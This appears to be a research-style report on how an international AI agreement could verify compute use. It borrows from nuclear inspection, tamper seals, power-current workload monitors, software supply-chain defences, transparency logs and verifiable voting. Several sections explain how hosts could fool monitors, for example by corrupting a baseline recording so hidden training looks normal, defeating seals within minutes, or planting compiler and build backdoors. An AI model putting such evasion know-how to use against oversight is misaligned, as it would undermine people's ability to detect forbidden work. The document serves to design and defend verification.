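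The builders used ordinary commercial parts so that unauthorised changes would be easier to see. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could have every module except the one that had processed the data. An inspector would most want to open that module, but it has handled the host's secrets, so the inspector has to check copies of it beforehand.

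The two countries tested the system in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The barrier worked all four times they used it, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the bomb through the whole process.

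But the host had supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff had taken the measurements. The inspectors' high confidence rested partly on the exercise's assumption that they had already authenticated the equipment, which nobody had done. The host's security also lapsed, as inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and some had the chance to take unsupervised measurements. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors "will never be 100 per cent confident".

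They also faced what arms controllers call the initialisation problem. The barrier could show that the object matched the declaration, but not that it was a real bomb.

A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, had stricter security. The host would not describe how its containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could get around the seals or fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) adds that the engineers wrote the barrier's software in two versions to learn which would be easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level language, which is easier for people to read but needs a complex translation program that inspectors must also trust. The other was in assembly code, which is close to what the machine runs.

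By 2015, after eight years of development, the barrier could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool. They had learned to distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier as they worked together, and inspectors could mistake that familiarity for evidence.

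In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, two invented nuclear powers negotiated which equipment to use and how, as Hauck and Russell (2016) describe in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes their account of what went wrong. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their authentication tests or their reasons for rejecting a device, while the hosts expected an equal part in the testing because a botched test could make an honest state look guilty. Each side came to find the other obstructive. An AI agreement would do well to settle beforehand who may open which device, and whether a member that rejects one must say why.

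### Seals, cameras and signed data

A seal is meant to show inspectors whether anyone has opened an installed device while they were away. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* recounts that in December 2002 North Korea cut IAEA seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and interfered with the surveillance equipment there, then announced that it would expel the inspectors. Everyone knew about the tampering, but no seal could have prevented it.

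Most seals have done badly at revealing secret tampering, which is the harder test. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 79 seals without electronics, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team found fast, simple ways to tamper with all 79 undetected. A Los Alamos press release on its seal research gives times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than one second to the time needed to defeat it. The team later extended its work to hundreds of designs, including electronic ones, with the same result.

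The researchers who tested the seals were specialists who could study and practise on each type, but a host state could do the same. They thought that minor, cheap changes would greatly improve many of the seals.

One such improvement is a random pattern that nobody can easily reproduce. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors added glitter in glue to seals that the host had supplied, photographed the result, and later flicked between old and new photographs to compare them. The comparison worked very well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, others were hard to photograph where they were placed, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the method might be adequate for short periods but wanted new ideas for longer ones, when a host has time to find a weakness. A host would have that time with equipment in A's data centre,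 which would stay there for years.

A tamper-evident enclosure applies the same idea to a whole box, so that opening it anywhere leaves damage. Electronic versions can also erase a secret key when they detect an intrusion. These enclosures suit unattended sensors that sign their data, because the enclosure protects the sensor and the key, and the signature protects the data outside the box.

The IAEA replaced its analogue cameras with digital ones, and Nuclear Engineering International listed better authentication and encryption among the benefits. The organisation that watches for nuclear tests receives signed data from stations around the world, many of them run by their host countries. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, puts the network at 300 stations.

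Neither the box nor the signature stops a host from staging false conditions in front of the sensor. The test-ban network has a natural defence because the shock from an underground explosion crosses borders and reaches stations in several countries. If a host falsified its own station's record, that record would contradict its neighbours' records. No one else's sensors pick up the current in one of A's servers, so any second source of evidence would have to be built separately.

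### The attempt on the OPCW

A state can also target the inspectors' own organisation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the treaty that bans those weapons, and Russia is a member. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, on 13 April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service, with British help, stopped an operation against the OPCW by a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

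DutchNews.nl (2018) reports that four men had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports with almost consecutive numbers. Their hired car had an antenna in the boot, pointed at the OPCW building, and devices for intercepting login details. The men carried €20,000 and $20,000 in cash and tried to destroy their phones when the Dutch stopped them. One had kept a receipt for a taxi from GRU headquarters. UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* reports that the Dutch government briefed the OPCW's director-general in October. The United States and Britain joined the Dutch in accusing Russia.

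The operation failed, so nobody knows what the team would have done with the passwords. Stolen logins could let an intruder read confidential reports from every member, and perhaps alter them, without touching any instrument in the field. A joint body for AI would hold similar reports, as well as spare sensors and the photographs that inspectors use to check seals, so its storerooms and networks would need as much protection as the equipment in A's servers. It would also depend on its host country's counter-intelligence service, as the OPCW did.

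### How many devices to check

Suppose the joint body has 10,000 sensors in A's data centre and wants to know whether A has altered any. It cannot take them all apart. If a share f of the sensors is altered, one randomly chosen sensor is sound with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The joint body wants that probability to be no more than 5 per cent, so that it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor. The number of checks it needs is

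n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the examination recognises only half of the altered sensors it meets, which has the same effect as halving f.

| Share of sensors altered | Checks needed if every alteration is recognised | Checks needed if half are recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 8 | 18 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula assumes a very large stock. If there were only 10,000 sensors and inspectors never checked the same one twice, they would need about 2,590 checks for the 0.1 per cent case instead of 2,995. That is still about a quarter of the sensors, and a thorough examination may ruin each sensor examined.

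The joint body may not need to find such small shares. A forbidden run lasting a year would need about 3,200 of A's 10,000 accelerators, so if each had one sensor, checking eight sensors would probably reveal an altered one.

The joint body would need more checks to cover a whole country. If A had 2 million accelerators in many data centres, the 3,200 in the secret run would be only 0.16 per cent of the total, and by the same arithmetic the joint body would need about 1,870 checks. The checks would also work only if A could not repair or swap a device after it was chosen and before it was checked.

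Random checks also do not protect against a flaw that inspectors cannot recognise. If the vendor built the same hidden fault into every sensor, f would be 100 per cent and the first sensor opened would contain the fault, but the joint body could not identify it without an agreed design for comparison.

### Devices around the chip

The attacks on attestation make a strong case for putting the monitor outside the accelerator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that separate devices avoid the worst hardware problems. Inspectors can add them to existing chips, and designers can make them simple and secure without slowing the chips. The proposed safeguards come largely from arms control: open designs that both sides vet, random tear-downs to reassure the host, tamper-evident enclosures to reassure the inspector, and physical limits on what a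 device can transmit.

Some devices would enclose the servers. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks it open, and expect development to take one to five years. But data centre staff open servers to repair them, so the inspector and host would need a joint procedure for every repair, and an accident could destroy the host's chips.

Baker and colleagues consider recording network traffic with devices that tap the connections between servers. These connections carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds and could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work. The encrypted links in Nvidia's newer systems are another obstacle, because A would have to turn the encryption off or share keys with equipment it trusts.

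*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data, compare it with the hashes, and have it checked in a facility that keeps it private. The design uses passive splitters, which divert part of the light in an optical fibre and contain no processor that someone could reprogram. Both sides jointly generate any random numbers the design needs, so neither can choose them. The taps are meant to stop the host from secretly sending the results of a forbidden training run out of the building by cable. They would not detect the run while it was happening.

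### Reading the current

The third option is to measure something physical, such as a chip's electricity supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded 17 AI models in training and in use. A program that had learned from labelled examples could then recognise training with 97 per cent accuracy in model families it had not seen, but the examples had to include forbidden work.

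*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the inspector records only the work that the operator has declared, and a program then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running a finished model or training. The program learned only from the recordings of the idle periods and the finished model. It then divided new recordings into five-second windows and compared each with what it had learned.

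It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. In a separate continuous test, it raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The recording of declared work is the weak point, and it can fail in two ways. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspector would notice the fault. When the recording contained some training, the monitor treated training as normal. It missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so to the inspector it would look like a working monitor.

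Kimpson compares this with the initialisation problem in warhead inspection, where the inspector must establish that the reference object is genuine. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recording in conditions where the operator cannot train, and to spread it over several days, because a monitor that relied on one day's recording wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run known training from time to time to see whether the monitor reacts. Testing with obvious training is not enough, because one of the corrupted monitors still caught it but missed a less obvious kind.

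The results come from one accelerator and a small model with 168 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A large data centre runs many models under changing loads, and the recording would have to include all of them. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, because other undeclared computing set it off as reliably as training did.

If each of the 10,000 accelerators at A's site gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. The joint body could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, but no one has tested that rule on a real cluster.

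The other problem is physical. Kimpson assumes that the inspector controls the probe and that the operator cannot touch it, which in A's data centre would depend on the seals, enclosures and custody described above. The joint body also could not save money by fitting probes to a random sample of accelerators, because A could see which ones had no probe and use those. Random selection works when the host cannot predict the checks, so the probes would have to move without warning or cover every machine.

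Getting the host to clear the equipment would be difficult too. Roche recovered a secret key from a security chip by measuring its electromagnetic signals, and A might fear that a sensitive current probe could reveal more than the type of work. A filter that removed fast variations might satisfy both sides. In Kimpson's recordings, over 99 per cent of the variation during training was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, far below the speed of the chip's own operations. Someone would still have to test what a spy could learn from the signal that remained.

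### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Baker is cautiously optimistic about borrowing from arms control. The strongest system in each of three groups of nuclear treaties has no known major failure, though some violations may have gone undetected. Earlier and weaker systems failed, most notably in Iraq, which came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Baker concludes that governments should develop secure inspection methods for chips early and start with a limited system that they can strengthen.

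AI monitoring differs most clearly from nuclear monitoring in the number of devices it could need. Britain and Norway built two information barriers, and 300 stations monitor the world for nuclear tests. Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring of AI could require a sensor or tap for every data centre accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before. Using one sensor per rack would greatly reduce the number but make it easier to hide work. Joint custody, in which people from both sides are present whenever anyone handles a device, is practical for ten detectors but hardly imaginable for a million.

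The equipment also changes much faster. Britain and Norway spent eight years on a barrier that was still a research tool when they finished. Nvidia went from its Hopper accelerators to Vera Rubin in about half that time. Each generation draws power and connects to neighbouring accelerators differently, so the joint body would need new recordings and perhaps new sensors before it had finished vetting the old ones. Designs that measure something general, such as the power entering a rack, should last longer than those that depend on a particular chip.

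Inspectors who miss plutonium on one visit can still detect it months later, using a detector they bring with them and take home. A training run leaves no comparable material in the chips, so the monitor has to be there during the run, unattended in the host's building.

AI is easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. Inspectors may never see inside a warhead, but a joint body can buy the same accelerators that A uses, run honest work on them and learn what it looks like. Baker and colleagues suggest making reference recordings on the inspectors' own hardware, which would keep A from corrupting them. It is not yet clear whether a recording from one chip is accurate enough to serve as a reference for another. Kimpson used the same accelerator throughout, and the recordings still varied noticeably from day to day.

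## Protecting the reporting software and its records

The joint body would see the readings from A's meters, probes and chips only through the reporting software. Measuring that software at start-up does not reveal a backdoor inserted before the software was approved, or protect a report after it leaves the server. The table covers the stages from source code to stored report.

| Step | Main defence | What remains exposed |
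|---|---|---|
| Writing | Review by people from several member states | A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake |
| Building | Independent rebuilds that must match exactly | Malicious source code; a corrupt tool that every builder uses |
| Signing | Keys in separate hardware; approval by several people | Whatever went wrong before the signature |
| Updating | A public log of every release | A host that delays repairs |
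| Collecting readings | Signed and numbered readings | A meter or sensor that someone has deceived |
| Sending | Encryption, signatures and deadlines | A host that cuts the connection |
| Storing | A transparency log with witnesses | False entries; loss of the reports themselves |

### Writing the code

Programmers usually guard against bad changes by requiring a second person to approve each one. But reviewers tend to give less scrutiny to a colleague who has done good work for years, and much of any large program comes from shared open-source components that a few volunteers maintain.

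XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system, is one such component. One volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably invented, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing a hidden backdoor, which anyone with a particular private key could have used to take over affected computers remotely.

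Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, when it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. He had noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Attacks on shared components have continued. *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on checking software packages, cites a compromise of axios that year, a component that many web programs use.

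Two or three years of patient, helpful work would cost a state little. A member could also place an engineer on the team that writes the reporting software. Freund was lucky, but he could follow up his suspicion because he had the program on his own machine and could read its code. If the vendor and the joint body were the only ones able to examine the reporting software, far fewer people might happen to notice a problem.

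### Building the program

Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into machine code. The compiler usually runs on a dedicated build server and produces the file that customers install.

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas company that sold network management software called Orion. They added malicious code to Orion during the build, so a reviewer who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update starting in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the White House later said the intruders had gone on to break into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

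The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code in December 2020, while investigating a breach of its own network. By then, nine months after the first bad update, A could have completed two forbidden runs of 116 days each.

Reproducible builds are the main defence against this kind of attack. *Lila* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if the same source code, built in a defined software environment, always produces the same file, bit for bit. Anyone with the source code can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. A, B and the joint body could each build the reporting software on their own machines. An intruder who altered the build on one server would cause a mismatch, and would have to alter all three builds in the same way to avoid it.

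Ordinary builds often fail this test even when no one has tampered with them. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) gave the example of a build that writes the current time into the file, so that two builds made a minute apart differ. Some participants saw little value in identical results and preferred provenance, meaning verifiable data about how a build took place. Provenance may suit a company tracking its own products, but it would reassure A and B less, because the data come from the side that ran the build or from an intruder in its build system.

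A reproducible build offers protection only if someone repeats it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that much important software, such as the Chromium browser, is already reproducible, but that very few independent verifiers exist. Verifiers should be easier to find for an AI agreement, because it would involve a small number of programs and several governments with a strong motive to check them.

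Rebuilding would not expose malicious source code, since every builder would produce the same malicious program. Rebuilding might have helped with XZ Utils, where part of the backdoor was in the package that users downloaded but not in the public repository.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Matching builds can still be wrong if every builder uses the same corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, usually built by an older version of the same compiler. Thompson imagined a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and, when compiling it, copies the code for both behaviours into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the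 source, and each new compiler built this way will still insert the backdoor.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a method for checking a suspect compiler in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The method, called diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler of unrelated origin. The checker uses this second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, which produces a trial compiler. The trial compiler's machine code will not match the suspect's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way, but it should behave as the source code specifies.

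The checker then uses the trial compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from that source code, the new file should be identical to the suspect, bit for bit, because the suspect would have produced the same output when it built itself. A hidden trick in the suspect would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained a matching trick.

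The method requires the suspect compiler to build reproducibly, and Wheeler showed that it works on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. The second compiler can be slow or have unrelated faults. A and B could each supply a second compiler. Neither would have to trust the other's, since a hidden trick would go undetected in both tests only if both of their compilers contained it too.

A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code. The computers that run the test could also be compromised, so it would help if the two sides used different makes of processor.

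### Signing and updating

The program should be signed only after the independent builders confirm that their hashes match. The compromised SolarWinds update carried a genuine signature because attackers had altered the software before it was signed. A separate hardware device can hold the signing key and require several people to approve each use. A's servers then refuse any version without a valid signature.

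As with firmware, A might delay a software update so that it can keep exploiting a known flaw that the update would fix, and false version reports could hide the delay.

The vendor, or whoever controls the update key, might also sign a version that spies on A and send it only to A's site. Every other member would see the ordinary version, and their rebuilds would match it. The members need a way to confirm that they all see the same list of releases.

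### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't alter without detection. It is built as a hash tree. Suppose the log has eight entries, each describing one release of the reporting software. The operator hashes every entry, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the process leaves two hashes and then one, called the root. A change to any entry would change the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both.

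A member can confirm that a release is in the log without downloading the whole list. To prove that entry 3 is present, the operator supplies three hashes: h4 for entry 4, h12 for the pair of entries 1 and 2, and h5678 for the last four entries. The member computes h3 from the entry itself and works upwards:

root = h(h(h12, h(h3, h4)), h5678)

If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Forging one would require finding a different entry that produces the same root, which is infeasible.

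Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 2^3 = 8. A million entries need 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and a billion need 30. With 32-byte hashes, the proof for a million entries takes up 640 bytes, while a full list of the hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

The operator must also show that it has only added to the log and never rewritten it. Suppose the joint body saved the root when the log had four entries and now receives a root for eight. The old root is the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The operator sends h5678, and the joint body checks that

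new root = h(old root, h5678).

If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the two sides would not match. This is called a consistency proof. It takes a few more hashes when the log sizes are less convenient, but at most 21 for a log of a million entries.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs from the start and show one to A and the other to everyone else. Each log would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so A would discover the deception only by comparing roots with another member.

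Witnesses close this gap. A witness is a separate organisation that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Members reject any root without enough witness signatures. Suppose seven members each run a witness and a root needs five signatures. Two conflicting histories would need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Requiring six signatures would raise that minimum to five.

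Requiring more signatures makes the log easier to obstruct. If five of seven witnesses must sign, three have to refuse before the log stops, but if six must sign, two refusals are enough. In an agreement with two rival blocs, the parties would need to set the number so that neither bloc can deceive the other or halt the log alone.

### Logs that already protect web users and phones

The most mature example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, and created false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. In response, Google engineers designed the logging system and published its specification in 2013. Chrome and Safari now reject new certificates that lack evidence that they were logged.

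The logs let website owners notice false certificates, but don't prevent them. In 2015 Google found a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Staff at Symantec, then a large issuer, had created it during a test. After further problems emerged, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Browsers usually accept signed promises from at least two logs to add the certificate soon, typically within a day, instead of waiting for an inclusion proof. Apple forbids its approved logs from presenting conflicting views of the tree at different times or to different parties, but someone has to compare views to catch a violation. The treaty's log would handle far less traffic, so members could insist on the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures before accepting a release.

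An accidental error can also put a log out of use. In 2021 a single wrong bit appeared in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. DigiCert could not correct the error without contradicting roots it had already signed, so it had to stop adding to the log. The joint body would need a spare log and an agreed way to move to it, or any such fault could look like an attempt to alter past records.

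Apple uses a log to control what software may run on its servers for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too large for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurements of all the service's software in a public transparency log. Before sending a request, a phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches a logged release. Apple would therefore have to record a special version in the log before it could use that version to read someone's data.

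Apple also promises to publish the software for researchers to inspect, either within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates are available, whichever comes sooner. Researchers receive the machine code of every release but only some of the source code. Ninety days is too long for a treaty, because A's 10,000 accelerators could perform 78 per cent of a forbidden run in that time. Treaty members would need to see the source code and repeat the build before the software went into use.

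The joint body could adopt Apple's rule in reverse by rejecting reports from any server whose software is not in the log. But the rule is only as reliable as the attestation, so stealing an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, would defeat both.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, having previously run it only in its own. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the security requirements stayed the same, including the promise that outsiders can verify the software. This makes the arrangement slightly more like a treaty, because Apple now depends on equipment in another company's buildings. But Google is a business partner under contract, not a state under suspicion as A would be.

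Apple still designs the phone that does the checking and writes the software the phone checks, though it commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over how servers enter the service. A treaty would have to go further and divide these roles among its members. A public record also does not make software free of flaws. In August 2026, Belfiore reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* that a researcher had earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in the service.

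### From the meter to the stored report

If each meter signs and numbers the readings it sends to the reporting software, neither A nor a flaw in that software can change or drop one unnoticed. Readings from simpler sensors, such as a power meter with no key of its own, are signed and numbered only when they reach the software, so the cable between the sensor and the software needs a seal or an enclosure.

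A controls part of the network that carries the reports. Encryption and signatures protect their contents, and if each report also contains the hash of the previous one, a missing report can be detected. A can still cut the connection, so the site should store its reports during an outage and send them afterwards. The joint body should give late reports less weight, because a host with a stolen key would have had time to invent them.

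The joint body can record reports in a second transparency log. A would not want its chip use made public, so the log would hold only hashes, each made from a report and a random number. The random number would prevent anyone from guessing a report's contents and checking the guess against the hash. (Some election systems publish encrypted votes on a similar public board.) Witnesses need only the roots and the proofs, so they would learn nothing about A's work except how many reports it sends.

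If each of A's 1,250 servers sent a report every hour, the log would gain 30,000 entries a day and pass a million in 34 days. The joint body could return an inclusion proof for each report as a receipt, which would protect A as well as its rivals. If an insider at the joint body later deleted a report that cleared A of an accusation, A could produce its own copy and prove that the joint body had received it. An insider who deleted an awkward report to help A would leave a hash with no matching report.

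If someone destroyed the joint body's archive, the reports could not be recovered from their hashes. Several members should therefore keep encrypted copies of the archive in different countries.

### A permanent record of a false entry

All these measures protect an entry only after someone makes it. If the entry was false to begin with, the log will preserve it with the same proofs and signatures as a true one.

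A recent proposal depends heavily on records that AI companies write themselves. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and have an auditor verify the figures. The aim is to let a company prove that it has slowed down by moving computing power from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research.

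Each company would keep a database that accounts for all its computing, measured in GPU hours. Each entry would give the type of chip, the period, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also identify the code and the data. Entries for running a finished model would give the model's name, the amount of text it processed, and whether its output was used for training. They would also include transcripts, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep any.

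The company would then convert the hours used on different chips into a common unit and classify each job, partly with AI and partly by hand, by whether it improves AI capabilities. It would publish the totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks. An invented example shows 64 per cent of computing going to capabilities research, 19 per cent going to serving customers and 7 per cent sitting idle. The company would also publish its methods, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, with those that used more computing proportionally more likely to be picked.

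If a tenth of the computing in that group really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including some of it. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between the two kinds of research is hard to define and has many edge cases.

The auditor would be an independent third party. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier post from the same group, the AI Futures Project, suggests third-party or government auditors with as much access as privileged employees. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditors' work into two tasks. They must confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's account, and that the company has no hidden computing. A tamper-evident log would help with the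 first task because the company could not revise its account later. It would help little with the second because hidden chips produce no entries.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company that tried hard to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then, but nobody has tested this in a real audit. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in their introduction to the proposal that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

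The effect of a 6 per cent error depends on the total number of accelerators. If A could hide 6 per cent of its 10,000 accelerators, those 600 chips would need more than five years to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. With 2 million accelerators across the country, 6 per cent would be 120,000 chips, which could reach the limit in under ten days. An agreement that limits single training runs would therefore have to cap the absolute amount of unexplained computing. A percentage is more useful for Dean and Larsen's purpose of comparing how companies divide their resources.

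Their proposal also relies on national law. Companies would publish the figures through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures, so that executives have a reason to check the figures themselves. But a state that hides a training run has no regulator above it, and could prosecute an employee who told the joint body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest calls for continuous verification that can withstand deception, and the joint body would need something like that level from the beginning.

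A false entry can still be useful to inspectors, because it commits the host to one account of what it ran. Suppose A records a forbidden run in March as climate simulation. If electricity records or a former employee later cast doubt on the entry, A cannot relabel the run as something more plausible. It would have to produce the climate data, code and results that the entry implies, and the inspectors could ask to rerun a sample of the work.

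## What verifiable voting shows about trusting results without trusting machines

Election officials have long faced the problem of records that are wrong from the start. If a touch-screen voting machine stores a vote for the wrong candidate, the record looks normal, and protecting it will not recover the vote the person meant to cast. Cryptographers and statisticians have therefore looked for ways to run elections so that people can check the result even if they distrust every machine involved.

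### Results that do not depend on software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may be faulty or even malicious, as long as any fault that changes the outcome leaves evidence people can find.

A voting machine that records votes only in its own memory, for example, is software-dependent because officials have no second record to compare with the first. If the machine also prints a slip that the voter reads before it drops into a sealed box, a hand count of the slips can expose a wrong electronic total. If the law accepts the slips as ballots, the system is strongly software-independent, meaning officials can correct the result without rerunning the election.

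Rivest and Wack did not think that testing or certification could replace a second record. Checking the installed software confirms that a machine runs the certified version, but that version may contain errors. Attestation has the same limit. They cited a voting system that could hold only 3,000 votes, although officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to re-run part of the election. Tests on election day would probably have missed the fault.

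They also opposed having another company's machine keep the second record, because both records would still come from software. A joint body that compared logs from an Intel server and an AMD server would rely on that kind of second record.

*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) calls software independence mandatory for secure elections, partly because foreign states now act as adversaries and most voting systems cannot show which software is installed. The United States included the principle in its voluntary voting guidelines in February 2021.

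The definition has gaps, however. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) notes that it does not make clear what counts as software, or what rules out a system that reports an error after every election, even correct ones. Such a system would flag every wrong result, but its reports would be useless for telling wrong results from correct ones. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that the definition does not specify what evidence people should trust instead of the software, and that a paper trail is unconvincing unless officials ensure it is complete and intact.

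### One ballot from the screen to the count

Some systems use cryptography to produce the evidence. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) describes three checks. The voter can check that the machine recorded the choice she made (cast as intended), and she can find her encrypted vote on a public list (recorded as cast). Anyone can check that the total follows from the list (tallied as recorded).

Helios, a web-based voting system from 2008, and ElectionGuard, a free toolkit Microsoft released in 2019, both work roughly as follows. Suppose a voter called Maria answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The machine stores her answer as 1 (a "no" would be 0) and encrypts it with the election's public key and a fresh random number. Without the random number, every "yes" would look the same once encrypted, and anyone could sort the votes by comparing them.

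The machine then gives Maria a short code, which is a hash of her encrypted ballot. It can no longer change the ballot without changing the code. It waits until she has the code before asking whether she wants to cast the ballot or challenge it.

If Maria challenges it, the machine must reveal the random number. She can then repeat the encryption on another device, using software from a party or newspaper she trusts, and compare the codes. If the machine had encrypted "no", it could not produce a random number that made the codes match for "yes". The challenge reveals how she voted, so that ballot does not count and she fills in a new one. Cryptographers call this a Benaloh challenge, after its inventor, Josh Benaloh.

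If Maria casts the ballot, the system posts it in encrypted form on a public bulletin board, which hash trees and witnesses can protect from later changes. She can look up her code that evening. The code does not reveal her vote, so she could not use it to prove to a vote buyer or an employer how she voted.

Nobody has to decrypt individual ballots to count them, because multiplying encrypted votes produces an encryption of their sum. Let g be a public number, s the secret key and K = g^s the public key. A vote m with random number r becomes the pair

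(g^r, g^m × K^r).

Multiplying two such pairs, part by part, adds the exponents, so the result is an encryption of m₁ + m₂. The table shows three votes with g = 2, s = 3 and K = 8. Every figure in the right-hand column is a remainder after division by 23.

| Vote | Random number | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (16, 4) |
| 0 | 5 | (9, 16) |
| 1 | 3 | (8, 12) |
| Product of all three | | (2, 9) |

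To decrypt the product, the people who hold the secret key raise its first part to the power s, which gives 2³ = 8. They then find the total t for which 8 × 2^t leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Since 8 × 4 = 32 = 23 + 9, 2^t must be 4 and the total is 2. Real elections use numbers with hundreds of digits, so nobody can find the secret key by trial and error.

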